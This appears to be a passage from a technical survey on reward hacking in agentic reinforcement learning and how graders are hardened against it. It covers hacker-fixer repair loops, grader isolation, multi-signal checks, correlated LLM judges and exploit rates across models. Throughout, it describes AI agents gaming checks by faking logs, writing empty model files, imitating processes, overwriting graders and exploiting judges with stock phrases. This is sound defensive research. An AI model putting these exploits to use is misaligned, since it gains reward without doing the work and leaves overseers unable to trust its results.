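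Two audits measured how often such fakes are possible. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reported that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable, and the October study reported 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both audits drew tasks from the same five collections and used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers. The researchers told these models to pass each check without doing the task and didn't show them the grader's source code. They counted a task as hackable if at least one attempt passed the grader and a language-model judge confirmed the hack. They inspected the first 49 such tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

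The higher share in October most likely comes from a change in how the researchers counted tasks that appear in more than one collection. It doesn't mean that graders got worse or models got better at cheating, since both audits report 4,848 passing attempts and the same 3,632 hacks, which are also the hacks in Terminal Wrench. Both also report 238 hackable tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The difference is in the Terminal-Bench collections, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 85 in June to 171 in October. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, it rose from 13 to 47 of the same 89 tasks.

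Both figures are lower bounds on what a determined model could do, because three models with a limited number of attempts won't find every vulnerability.

### A loop of attacks and repairs

Many tasks allow several different fakes, so repairing one hole often leaves others open. The October study therefore alternates attacks and repairs. On command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna plays every role in the loop, and the researchers later test the repaired graders against stronger models. After the automatic separation described above, each round goes like this:

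1. The attacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's source code and the output specification but can't change them. Later attempts can draw on a record of the failed ones.
2. A judge decides whether a rewarded attempt was a hack or a legitimate solution.
3. If it was a hack, the fixer changes the grader, the output specification or the settings of the agent's environment. It can't change the task's instruction.
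4. The system validates the repair. If the repair fails, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again a limited number of times.
5. An accepted repair becomes the target of the next round.

The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It stops earlier if all three attacks in a round fail, the system has already accepted at least one repair, and no attempt has earned full reward against the current version.

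One SETA task shows how the repairs build on each other. The agent had to fix a program that should ask its worker processes to stop, give them time to finish, and forcibly end any that don't. The attacker began by writing the log entries that the workers would have produced. The fixer responded by making the grader observe the processes directly and by narrowing the output specification from the whole application folder to the program's single file.

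The attacker then submitted a program that rewrote the stubborn worker so that it stopped when asked. After the fixer blocked that, two further attacks used imitation workers. The last repair ran the submitted program without privileges and put the real worker scripts where that program couldn't modify them. The next three attacks failed. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, had beaten the separated grader in all three attempts when it could see the source code. It failed in all three attempts against the repaired grader, and its honest solutions passed every time.

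### Three gates for a repair

The easiest way to block an attack is to reject more submissions, including honest ones, so the system accepts a repair only if it passes three gates.

During patch review, a language model compares the grader before and after the repair. It blocks repairs that remove a meaningful check without replacing it, hide the tests, or require more numerical accuracy than the benchmark does. It allows a repair to loosen a rule that was rejecting honest work.

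The system replays a stored set of honest solutions against the repaired grader, and all of them must pass. The set contains the reference solution and successful attempts by weaker models, which are first checked to confirm they aren't hacks.

In a fresh blind solve, a model attempts the task from the original instruction, without seeing the grader or any solution. If it passes, its solution joins the stored set.

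The blind solve can catch mistakes that replay misses. One task was to write a command-line program that classifies images. A repair narrowed the output specification to a list of the files the fixer expected, and all 11 stored solutions passed. But the new solver had written a launcher that depended on a file missing from the list, so the launcher failed and the system rejected the repair. The fixer then added the file to the list and kept its new checks against faked answers.

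### Results on Terminal Bench

The researchers tested the graders on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts at each task under each condition. They told the attacker to cheat in all three attack conditions, which differed only in what else it received. The attacker without hints got only the task and that instruction. The attacker with hints also got eight exploit patterns from public reports, all of which hijack programs or processes in an environment that the agent shares with the grader. The attacker with the source saw the current grader's code and output specification but got no hints.

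The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model told to cheat earns the reward without doing the task. The last row gives the benign solve rate.

| Condition | Original grader | After separation | After the repair loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
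| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

None of the attack rates measures how often a model hacks in ordinary runs (the exploit rate). Even the 12.1% comes from a model that was trying to cheat. The tasks are also unrepresentative, because the researchers chose ones that Luna could both solve and hack.

Separation had the largest effect on attacks with hints, because exploits that hijack a shared environment could no longer reach the grader. After separation, attacks with hints succeeded less often than attacks without them, probably because the hints led Opus 5 to spend its attempts on routes that no longer worked.

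Separation did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the source, because it could target weaknesses in the tests directly. The loop reduced this attacker's success rate by 33 percentage points, to 63.1%. The remaining successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of tasks, and about 88% of its attempts on those tasks succeeded. If every attempt on every task had the same 63.1% chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once on 95% of tasks.

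The rate of honest solves fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%, a difference of six in 306 attempts that could be due to chance. This rate is based only on the grader's reward, so it would also count as honest any solve in which the solver took a shortcut unprompted.

The pattern was similar for the other two attackers. When the attackers could see the source, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate was 82.4% on the original graders, 89.9% after separation and 49.3% after repair. The corresponding rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 83.3%, 78.4% and 40.2%. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged which rewarded attempts, including its own, were hacks, so the judgments weren't fully independent.

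The first two rounds reduced Opus 5's success rate with the source more than the next thirteen combined. The rate was 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

### Which parts of the loop matter

The researchers also ran the loop with parts removed. The table shows the final rates per attempt, again for Opus 5.

| Version | Attack without hints | Attack with hints | Attack with source | Honest attempts |
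| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| No separation | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Fixed output specification | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Loop's attacker can't see the source | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| No validation of repairs | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

When the grader wasn't isolated from the agent, fifteen rounds of repair barely affected the known exploits. The tests a fixer adds don't help if the agent controls the program that runs them.

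The output specification matters almost as much against an attacker who has the source code. When the fixer could change the tests but not the list of files, the attacker's success rate ended at 86.6%, versus 63.1% with the full loop. A designer who moves the grader to a separate container but still copies the whole working folder therefore gets only part of the benefit.

Showing the grader's source to the loop's attacker partly made up for the attacker's weakness. Without the source, Luna made little progress after the second round, and the final graders were hardly better than the separated ones when Opus 5 attacked them with access to the source. The attacker used to test a grader should therefore see its source, even though the agent being trained shouldn't.

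Removing all validation gave the lowest attack rates in the table but lowered the benign solve rate by 20 points, mostly within two rounds. The low attack rates are partly misleading, because a grader that rejects everything also rejects every attack. An attack success rate therefore means little without the benign solve rate.

The evidence for each individual gate is weaker. Honest solves fell to 87.6% without replay, but stayed at 91.5% without the blind solve and were 93.5% without patch review, slightly higher than with the full loop. The gates may catch some of the same problems, so examples like the missing file are better evidence for the blind solve than these averages.

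The researchers also compared the loop with a simpler method, which collects up to 15 successful attacks on the separated grader and makes a single repair. With the same gates, Opus 5 still had an attack success rate of 83.3% after this repair when it could see the source. In the Astropy task, the single repair kept a comparison function that the submitted code could replace. The loop's attacker found this weakness in the first repaired version, and the fixer then removed it. However, the loop cost about six times as much as the single repair, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

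### Repairs that reject honest work

With weaker validation, repairs can reduce legitimate solves as well as attacks, as happened in the June loop. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer and left the grader in the agent's environment. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. Its benign solve rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a model had to solve each task again before the system accepted a repair.

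In one of these tasks, the agent had to debug a logistic regression. To stop attackers from faking a signal that training had finished, the fixer compared the program's gradients with those of a reference solution. The check also rejected honest programs that added regularization, a standard technique that changes the gradients. A single fresh solve catches such a mistake only if the solver happens to use the affected approach. The stored solutions in the October loop make catching it more likely, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference in lost solves doesn't measure how much the stored solutions help.

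Zhong and colleagues had a much worse result on KernelBench, where they replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save time. The fixer blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code. The reference solution kept passing because it never calls that function, but nearly every honest submission needs the function. The final grader rejected all the honest solutions as well as all the attacks.

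At one point a fixer corrected the problem, and 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed. But fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs through a common store, and the next update brought the faulty restriction back. Sharing also spread useful repairs, and the final grader for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks. The October loop also shares notes between KernelBench tasks, but each repair based on them has to pass the gates for its own task.

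The researchers later had a model relax the two restrictions that were blocking honest work. In the final version, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts then passed, and no attack succeeded. The earlier version from round five had seemed secure only because it rejected nearly everything, and the same relaxation raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%.

### GPU kernels and generated tasks

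The October study repeated its tests on 53 KernelBench tasks, with the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra running the loop, and on 155 SETA tasks, with Luna. These are the rates per attempt for Opus 5:

| Tasks | Condition | Original | Separated | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelBench | Attack without hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Attack with hints | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
| | Attack with source | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
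| | Honest attempts | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| SETA | Attack without hints | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Attack with hints | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
| | Attack with source | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| | Honest attempts | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

On KernelBench, separation includes measuring GPU time from outside the process that runs the submitted code. This stopped nearly all attackers that couldn't see the source. But this result covers only large faked speedups, because an attack counted as successful only if the grader reported a speedup of at least 10 times. A faked fivefold speedup would count as a failed attack, although it could earn substantial reward in training.

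SETA is closer to the environments that developers generate for training, and the results there are less encouraging. More than a third of Opus 5's attacks without hints still succeeded after the repairs. The repairs also hurt honest work more, lowering the benign solve rate by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with the original graders. Many of these tasks have shallow checks, such as whether a report has the right form, so the fixer has to write a real test before isolation can protect it.

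The loop is cheap enough to use on large collections of tasks. Recorded model costs averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, but these figures leave out some of the judging and reviewing. At SETA's rate, hardening 10,000 generated tasks would cost about $16,500.

### Holes that the loop leaves open

The loop stops when its own attacker no longer finds attacks that work, which doesn't show that the grader is secure. On a KernelBench task about averaging numbers, the fixer made five repairs and the next three attacks failed. Opus 5 then found another attack, which ran the calculation on the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

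Training also gives an agent many more chances to find a remaining hole than a test with three attempts. If the agent finds one in only 1% of ordinary episodes, it would have about an 80% chance of finding it at least once in the 160 episodes of the earlier fixed hidden test example. The October study didn't train any agents on its repaired graders, so it doesn't show how much less they would learn to hack.

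The designer can keep up by continuing to run the loop during training, with a recent copy of the agent as the attacker. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation tend to find the same exploits, so the copy should rarely miss one that the agent would find. That seems plausible at the start of training, but the agent may later learn exploits that the copy hasn't, so the designer would have to replace the copy regularly.

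For milestones, the loop would also need a different criterion for a successful attack. In the October study's command-line tasks, an attack succeeded only if it earned the full reward. An attacker that faked one of three milestones would not meet that threshold, so the exploit would never reach the fixer. The designer should instead run the loop on each milestone check separately and count any undeserved milestone reward as a successful attack.

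Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the grader. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need different evaluation infrastructure, such as a system that records disk activity while the agent works.

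## Requiring several independent signals at once

A faked milestone that gets past an isolated grader often has to pass only one test. The agent that put a required setting in a comment passed because the test searched for the setting's text. A second test that started the service and timed the wait would have rejected the file. When a check requires several signals at once, it rewards a milestone only if every signal confirms it. If the milestone is a trained model, the signals might be a state diff, a re-run of the model, and a log kept by the environment.

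Let $s_i$ be 1 if signal $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let $w$ be the milestone's reward. A conjunction multiplies the signals, as the speed reward in Multi-step SWE does. A weighted sum adds them, using weights $a_i$ that total 1:

$$R_{\text{all}} = w \prod_{i=1}^{k} s_i, \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = w \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i s_i.$$

Suppose the milestone is worth 0.2, the three signals have equal weights, and an agent can fake the diff and the log but not the re-run. The agent gets nothing if all three signals are required, but a weighted sum gives it about 0.13 in every episode. An honest agent that reaches the milestone half the time, and gets nothing otherwise, averages 0.1. Under the weighted sum, faking therefore earns more until the honest agent succeeds in two-thirds of its attempts.

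### How the error rates combine

If three independent checks each pass 10% of fakes, only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of fakes pass all three. Requiring all three also produces more false negatives. If each check rejects 5% of honest work, the three together reject $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$.

The 0.1% depends heavily on independence. Suppose half of each check's false positives come from one weakness that all three checks share. Then 5% of fakes hit that weakness and pass everything. For the other 95%, each check passes a fake with probability $q = 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. The joint rate is

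$$0.05 + 0.95\,q^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times the independent figure. Adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring it below 5%.

| Rule | Fakes that pass | Honest work rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 10% | 5% |
| All three, independent errors | 0.1% | 14% |
| All three, half of each check's errors shared | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three, independent errors | 2.8% | 0.7% |

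The two-of-three rule is a good compromise against random errors, but an agent in training can learn which two checks are easiest to fake and ignore the third.

### Why average error rates mislead

The 0.1% pass rate applies to fakes drawn at random from some collection, which isn't how a trained policy chooses them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common fakes, and one passes all three checks every time while the others always fail, so the average pass rate is 0.1%. In a batch of 1,024 faked episodes, about one earns the reward, and the algorithm makes that fake more likely. Eventually the agent submits that fake nearly every time it fakes, and the pass rate approaches 100% even though the checks haven't changed.

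Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they survey that the damage depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs. In one of these studies, weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs, but such cases didn't become more common over 800 training steps. In another, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock reasoning phrase. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

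Designers can judge a set of checks by how much effort the easiest fake that passes all of them would take. A new check helps only if it increases that effort. If a grader already requires `model.pkl` to exist, also requiring it to be larger than a kilobyte and have a recent date adds two signals but almost no work for a faker, who can fill a new file with random bytes.

### What makes signals independent

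Signals are more likely to fail separately if they differ in data source, code and control.

One forgery can defeat every check that uses the same data source. Three tests that read `report.json` will all accept the same invented scores, however different their code is. Recomputing the scores from the raw data doesn't depend on that file.

Checks that share code, or the idea behind it, have the same problem. If a language model derives three checks from one reference solution, all three may fail to test for anything that solution never does. In AppWorld's tests for the work dinner, a dozen more assertions about who received a payment request would still have missed the duplicate unless one of them counted requests.

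The agent's control over the signals matters most when it has a shell. A state diff, a re-run and a log provide little independent evidence if all three are produced in a container where the agent is the administrator. At least one signal should come from a source the agent can't write to, such as a snapshot taken from outside the container or the environment's own record of requests.

A designer can test independence by running known fakes through every check and counting how many pass them all. If three checks each pass 10% of the fakes, about 0.1% should pass all three if the checks are independent. If 4% do, the checks share a weakness. Even if none of 300 fakes passed all three, the true rate could still be about 1%, and this estimate would apply only to fakes like those tested. The next section covers the evidence for using several defences together, including one measured combination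 of four.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Language models that grade the same work tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them doesn't necessarily provide independent signals. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

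Kohli converted the judges' shared errors into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ effective votes. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\varphi$, so a panel of any size with this correlation would have fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

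All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. The judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, so even if a rule had required all nine to agree, about one in eleven of the answers it accepted would have been wrong. Some items were ambiguous to people too, but differences in human disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

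Using newer models from different companies doesn't solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The shared-weakness example above corresponds to a lower correlation, about 0.47, so it isn't pessimistic.

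Among the six frontier models Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, so a check that required one of them to approve, along with the other judges, would probably reject a lot of honest work.

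These judges assessed fixed sets of answers, and none faced an agent trained to fool it. Gupta and Joshi reviewed methods for combining judges and reported that nobody had yet tested those methods in reinforcement learning. A designer who needs a judge for some part of a milestone will usually gain more from pairing it with a program than from adding a second judge.

### When a conjunction shrinks to one check

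*Gaia2* combines a judge with programs in this way, and its training runs revealed a gap. The benchmark simulates a phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and the environment records every event in its own log. The grader compares the agent's write actions with a reference list and passes the episode only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent called each writing tool the right number of times.
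- Exact fields, such as the identifier of the email it replied to, match the reference.
- A language-model judge accepts free text, such as the body of a message.
- Actions that depend on earlier ones came after them, and timed actions fell within an allowed window.

In a test on 450 human-labelled episodes, 99% of those the full grader accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a judge that assessed whole episodes alone. The full grader also rejected fewer correct episodes, 5% instead of 17%, even though requiring several signals at once usually increases such rejections. The improvement probably came from giving the judge an easier job, since it only had to compare short texts after programs had handled the rest.

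In search tasks, however, the only write action is the final message with the answer. An agent that sends one message has made the right number of write calls in the right order, so almost everything depends on the judge. This is why the code-filled messages in the training run described earlier could earn reward. In one of them, the agent announced that it had found the user's most common contact, but the message contained template code instead of the name.

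The researchers don't report hacking rates with or without the style check that stopped the exploit. A language model also performs that check, so it shares some weaknesses with the check it supports. Since the answers to search tasks are short, a program could test whether the message contains the expected name. That would be a more independent signal, and the judge could still reject a message that listed every contact.

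The high precision on labelled episodes did not prevent any of this. A designer should count the active signals separately for each task type, because a grader with many conditions may have only one that matters for a particular milestone.

### Penalties that can never earn reward

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum with a veto in *Lean4AgenticRL*, which trains agents on coding and command-line tasks. The agent plans its work in stages, and another model translates each stage's goals into conditions in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Code tests the conditions that a program can decide, and a language model judges the rest.

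Each step's reward combines the outcome of the task, $\alpha$, with the verdict on the current stage, $\beta$. Both are 1 for success and −1 for failure:

$$r = \alpha + b\beta, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the task is solved} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

The judge makes $\beta$ easy to farm. If a condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything. Six rules written in code therefore flag steps that only imitate work, such as the third consecutive run of a command, a command that does nothing, or a script that only prints fixed text. A flagged step gets −1, or $r$ if $r$ is lower. An unflagged step gets no bonus, so the agent can't earn extra reward just by satisfying the rules.

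| Step | Stage judged complete | Stage judged incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task solved, step not flagged | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task solved, step flagged | −1 | −1 |
| Task failed, step not flagged | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Task failed, step flagged | −1 | −1.2 |

To test the penalties, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them. The model solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, when trained with the penalties and 49.4% when trained without them. Without the penalties, it also repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, while with them such repetition almost disappeared. This evidence is useful because it comes from training, but it compares only two short runs and counts only rituals that the rules already cover, so it would miss any new ritual the agent invented.

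Claude Fable 5.1 audited 5,912 of the judge's stage verdicts and found 4.8% of them wrong, and hand checks of a sample supported its assessments. Although the average error rate was low, the policy trained without penalties quickly learned to exploit this kind of judge.

The penalties also leave a gap in the formula. The researchers use stage rewards only for groups of episodes in which no attempt, or at least 75% of attempts, solved the task. When every attempt fails, $\alpha$ is the same for all, so only the stage verdicts and penalties distinguish the steps. The training algorithm divides the differences by their standard deviation, so the small weight of 0.2 no longer limits their influence. A flagged step in a stage that the judge approved gets −1, which is higher than the −1.2 for an honest step in an unfinished stage. A penalty below −1.2 would put the flagged step below the honest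 one.

Rules like these can also penalize honest work. An agent that uses a "sleep" command to wait for a server to start has a good reason to do nothing. A flag should therefore remove only one step's reward, as it does here, and not the reward for the whole milestone.

### Weighting milestones by final success

A different approach is to let the final result determine how much each milestone is worth. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, do this without writing any milestone checks. Their method runs eight attempts at a task, merges identical situations from different attempts into one map, and looks for situations that successful attempts passed through. The score of such a situation $v$ depends partly on its lift,

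$$\ell(v) = \max\big(p(v) - p,\ 0\big),$$

where $p(v)$ is the success rate of the attempts that visited $v$ and $p$ is the success rate of the whole group. The score also rises with the share of successful attempts that visited $v$ and with how well connected $v$ is on the map. A further step raises the score of situations that brought the agent closer to the goal or led to better results than other actions from the same point.

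Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. All eight wrote a `report.json`, so the success rate among attempts with a report is 25% and the lift is zero. Three attempts, including both successful ones, produced a model that loads, so the success rate among those is 67% and the lift is 0.42. The method therefore gives more weight to the loadable model, without anyone having to decide in advance that the report is weak evidence.

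Qian and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store. With the full method, it solved 94.6% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.7% when all milestones had equal weight and the further step was left out. On WebShop the figures were 78.6% and 73.8%. Reliability weighting seems to help learning, but these experiments didn't measure hacking.

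As a replacement for a strict conjunction, it has several weaknesses:

- It trusts the final check. If the empty `model.pkl` passes, every situation that leads to it acquires a record of success, and the method reinforces the steps of the fake.
- It finds no milestones when every attempt fails. If an agent completes a task 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, and these are the tasks where milestone rewards would help most.
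- Eight attempts make a small sample. In the example above, an irrelevant situation that only one attempt visited has a one-in-four chance of belonging to a successful attempt. It would then get a lift of 0.75, more than the working model.
- It measures association. A strong attempt may include a pointless step, or a faked milestone alongside an honest final result, and both would gain weight.
- It rewards moves towards a milestone without charging for moves away, so an agent could in principle leave and return to collect the reward again.

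The method also needs situations to recur across attempts. In ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of moves began in a situation that several attempts had reached. Matches would be much rarer in shell environments, where two agents rarely leave exactly the same files.

It is safer to still require all the signals before giving any reward, and to use success rates only to set the size of the reward for a verified milestone. Fake milestones that fail the check then get no reward, and real milestones that rarely lead to success get a small one.

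### A conjunction for the pipeline

For the training step of the pipeline, the environment can provide a tool that runs the agent's training script and logs a hash of the resulting model. The milestone then needs three signals:

```
diff_ok  = only_expected_changes(before, after)
rerun_ok = (scores_match(model, report, agent_test_rows)
            and f1(model, fresh_rows) >= 0.70)
log_ok   = hash(model_file) == env_log.training_output_hash

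reward   = 0.2 if diff_ok and rerun_ok and log_ok else 0
```

The snapshots come from outside the sandbox, the re-run happens in an isolated grader, and the agent can't write to the environment's log. Each signal rejects something that another accepts:

| Submission | State diff | Re-run | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Empty `model.pkl` and invented scores | Pass | Fail | Fail |
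| Working model copied from elsewhere | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Training run that stops almost immediately | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Good model, but the agent deleted the raw data | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The training script could still pass all three checks without training a model, by loading a ready-made one and saving it under the required name. The diff would be normal, the model would work, and the log would contain a real run of the tool. Running the script again in a container that holds only the training data would usually expose this, because the ready-made model wouldn't be there.

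Requiring every signal to pass makes rewards for honest work sparser. With the 5% error rates used earlier, it rejects 14% of properly trained models. If all three milestones have this requirement, an episode that does everything right has a $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ chance of collecting every milestone reward. The requirement also removes partial credit. An honest model with an F1 of 0.65 gets no reward, while an equally weighted sum would give it 0.13.

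Requiring several signals at once can stall learning. If only 5% of attempts satisfy all the signals, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no milestone reward, so GRPO has no differences in milestone reward to learn from in those groups. Scarce reward may also encourage hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite their grader. The models stopped trying to hack after early attempts failed, then resumed most readily when reward was hard to earn honestly.

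Smaller milestones are a better remedy than partial reward for incomplete evidence. The designer could first reward correctly preprocessed data, then a model that beats a simple baseline, then an F1 of 0.70, each with its own conjunction of checks. Reducing each check's false negative rate from 5% to 1% would also help, by cutting the share of honest work that the conjunction rejects from 14% to 3%.

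## Which measures reduced hacking, and by how much

Researchers measure the effect of a defence against reward hacking in four ways, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

| Measurement | How researchers get it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit rate | Run finished models on ordinary tasks and count the runs that contain a hack | What the models would learn if the hacks earned reward |
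| Attack success rate | Tell a model to cheat and count the attempts that earn reward | How often a model would try without being told |
| Planted errors accepted | Submit work with known faults and count what the grader passes | Whether an agent would ever produce those faults |
| Hacking in training | Train a model against the grader and compare its reward with a better measure of its work | Hacks that the better measure also misses |

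If a designer removes an answer file that models used to copy, the exploit rate falls immediately. The attack success rate may barely change, because a model told to cheat looks for another way to do it, and any planted error that passed the check before still passes. If training continues, the agent may find another way to cheat without being told to.

Measured exploit rates can vary widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% on the standard tasks of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, while Claude Opus 5, when told to cheat, beat the original Terminal Bench graders in 69.9% of attempts. The models and tasks differ, but the instruction to cheat probably explains most of the gap.

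### Thirteen finished models

Thaman made the most direct comparison of several techniques, running 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in an ordinary environment and in a hardened one. The tasks form four families of six steps each. One family is the data pipeline from the running example. In the others, the agent traces a fault through service logs, speeds up a program, or rebuilds a dataset from scattered pieces. Each model attempted ten instances per family and 35 chains of one to seven dependent steps.

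The software logs every command and file access, then applies fixed rules to the log to decide whether the agent tried to hack the check. Reading the grader's metadata, editing a protected script, and producing a late-stage result without the files it depends on all count as exploits. A run counts as hacking even if the exploit failed or the final answer was right.

Thaman checked 100 of these verdicts by hand. Three of the 50 flagged runs were borderline cases that shouldn't have counted, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained a hack. A sample of 50 is a weak test for missed hacks, because up to 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain one, about as many as the rules found in the whole benchmark.

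| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
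| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining data, but only R1-Zero went straight from pretraining into reinforcement learning. It hacked far more often than the other model in every task family. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

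The hard tasks have two to ten times as much data as the standard tasks, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Every model hacked more often on the hard tasks, and the unweighted average hacking rate across the 13 models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Thaman concludes that models turn to shortcuts when honest work becomes much harder than the shortcut, and states that both versions had the same available exploits. However, the hard versions also contain more decoys, so the agents may have had more tempting files to open as well as more work.

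The evidence for the jump at five-step chains is weaker. The average exploit rate was 8.1%, or about five of the 65 chains of that length. Thaman reports the jump in all four families, but five exploits are too few to establish much about each one. In chains of five very simple tasks, such as checking email addresses, the average rate was 2.3%.

### Four defences, singly and together

Thaman tested each defence alone and then all four at once:

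| Defence | What changed | Exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The agent could read grading scripts and metadata next to its inputs | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | The sandbox held only the files the current step needs | 4.1% |
| Randomized outputs | File names varied, or later files had to carry a nonce | 5.2% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader ran outside the sandbox, parsed strictly and protected its files | 3.8% |
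| Step verification | The grader recomputed intermediate results or required logs from a supplied tool | 4.4% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% with all four defences, a difference well within chance.

Thaman takes the large combined effect as a sign that the defences cover different exploits. Some of them must overlap, though. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the 6.5 there were to remove. If each defence instead stopped its usual share of whatever the others let through, the combined rate would be

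$$6.5\% \times \frac{4.1}{6.5} \times \frac{5.2}{6.5} \times \frac{3.8}{6.5} \times \frac{4.4}{6.5} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The measured 0.8% is a little better than independent effects would predict. The confidence interval for the combined result implies roughly 3,000 observations in each environment. Even if Thaman tested each defence alone on that many, the half-point difference could be chance. The data fit independent effects about as well as they fit defences that reinforce one another.

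It's unclear which runs the 6.5% covers. Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 standard rates average only 4.6%. A mix with two hard tasks for every three standard ones would give about 6.4%. But hard tasks should also have lowered the success rate, which at 83.2% almost exactly matches the average of the success rates in the table above (83.1%).

The rates for single families are also odd. Each model had fewer than 100 observations per family, even counting every step and every chain, so one exploit would put its rate for that family above 1%. Yet some published family rates are as low as 0.3%, which cannot be a simple share of those runs. The large drop is still informative if both environments used the same mix of runs, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

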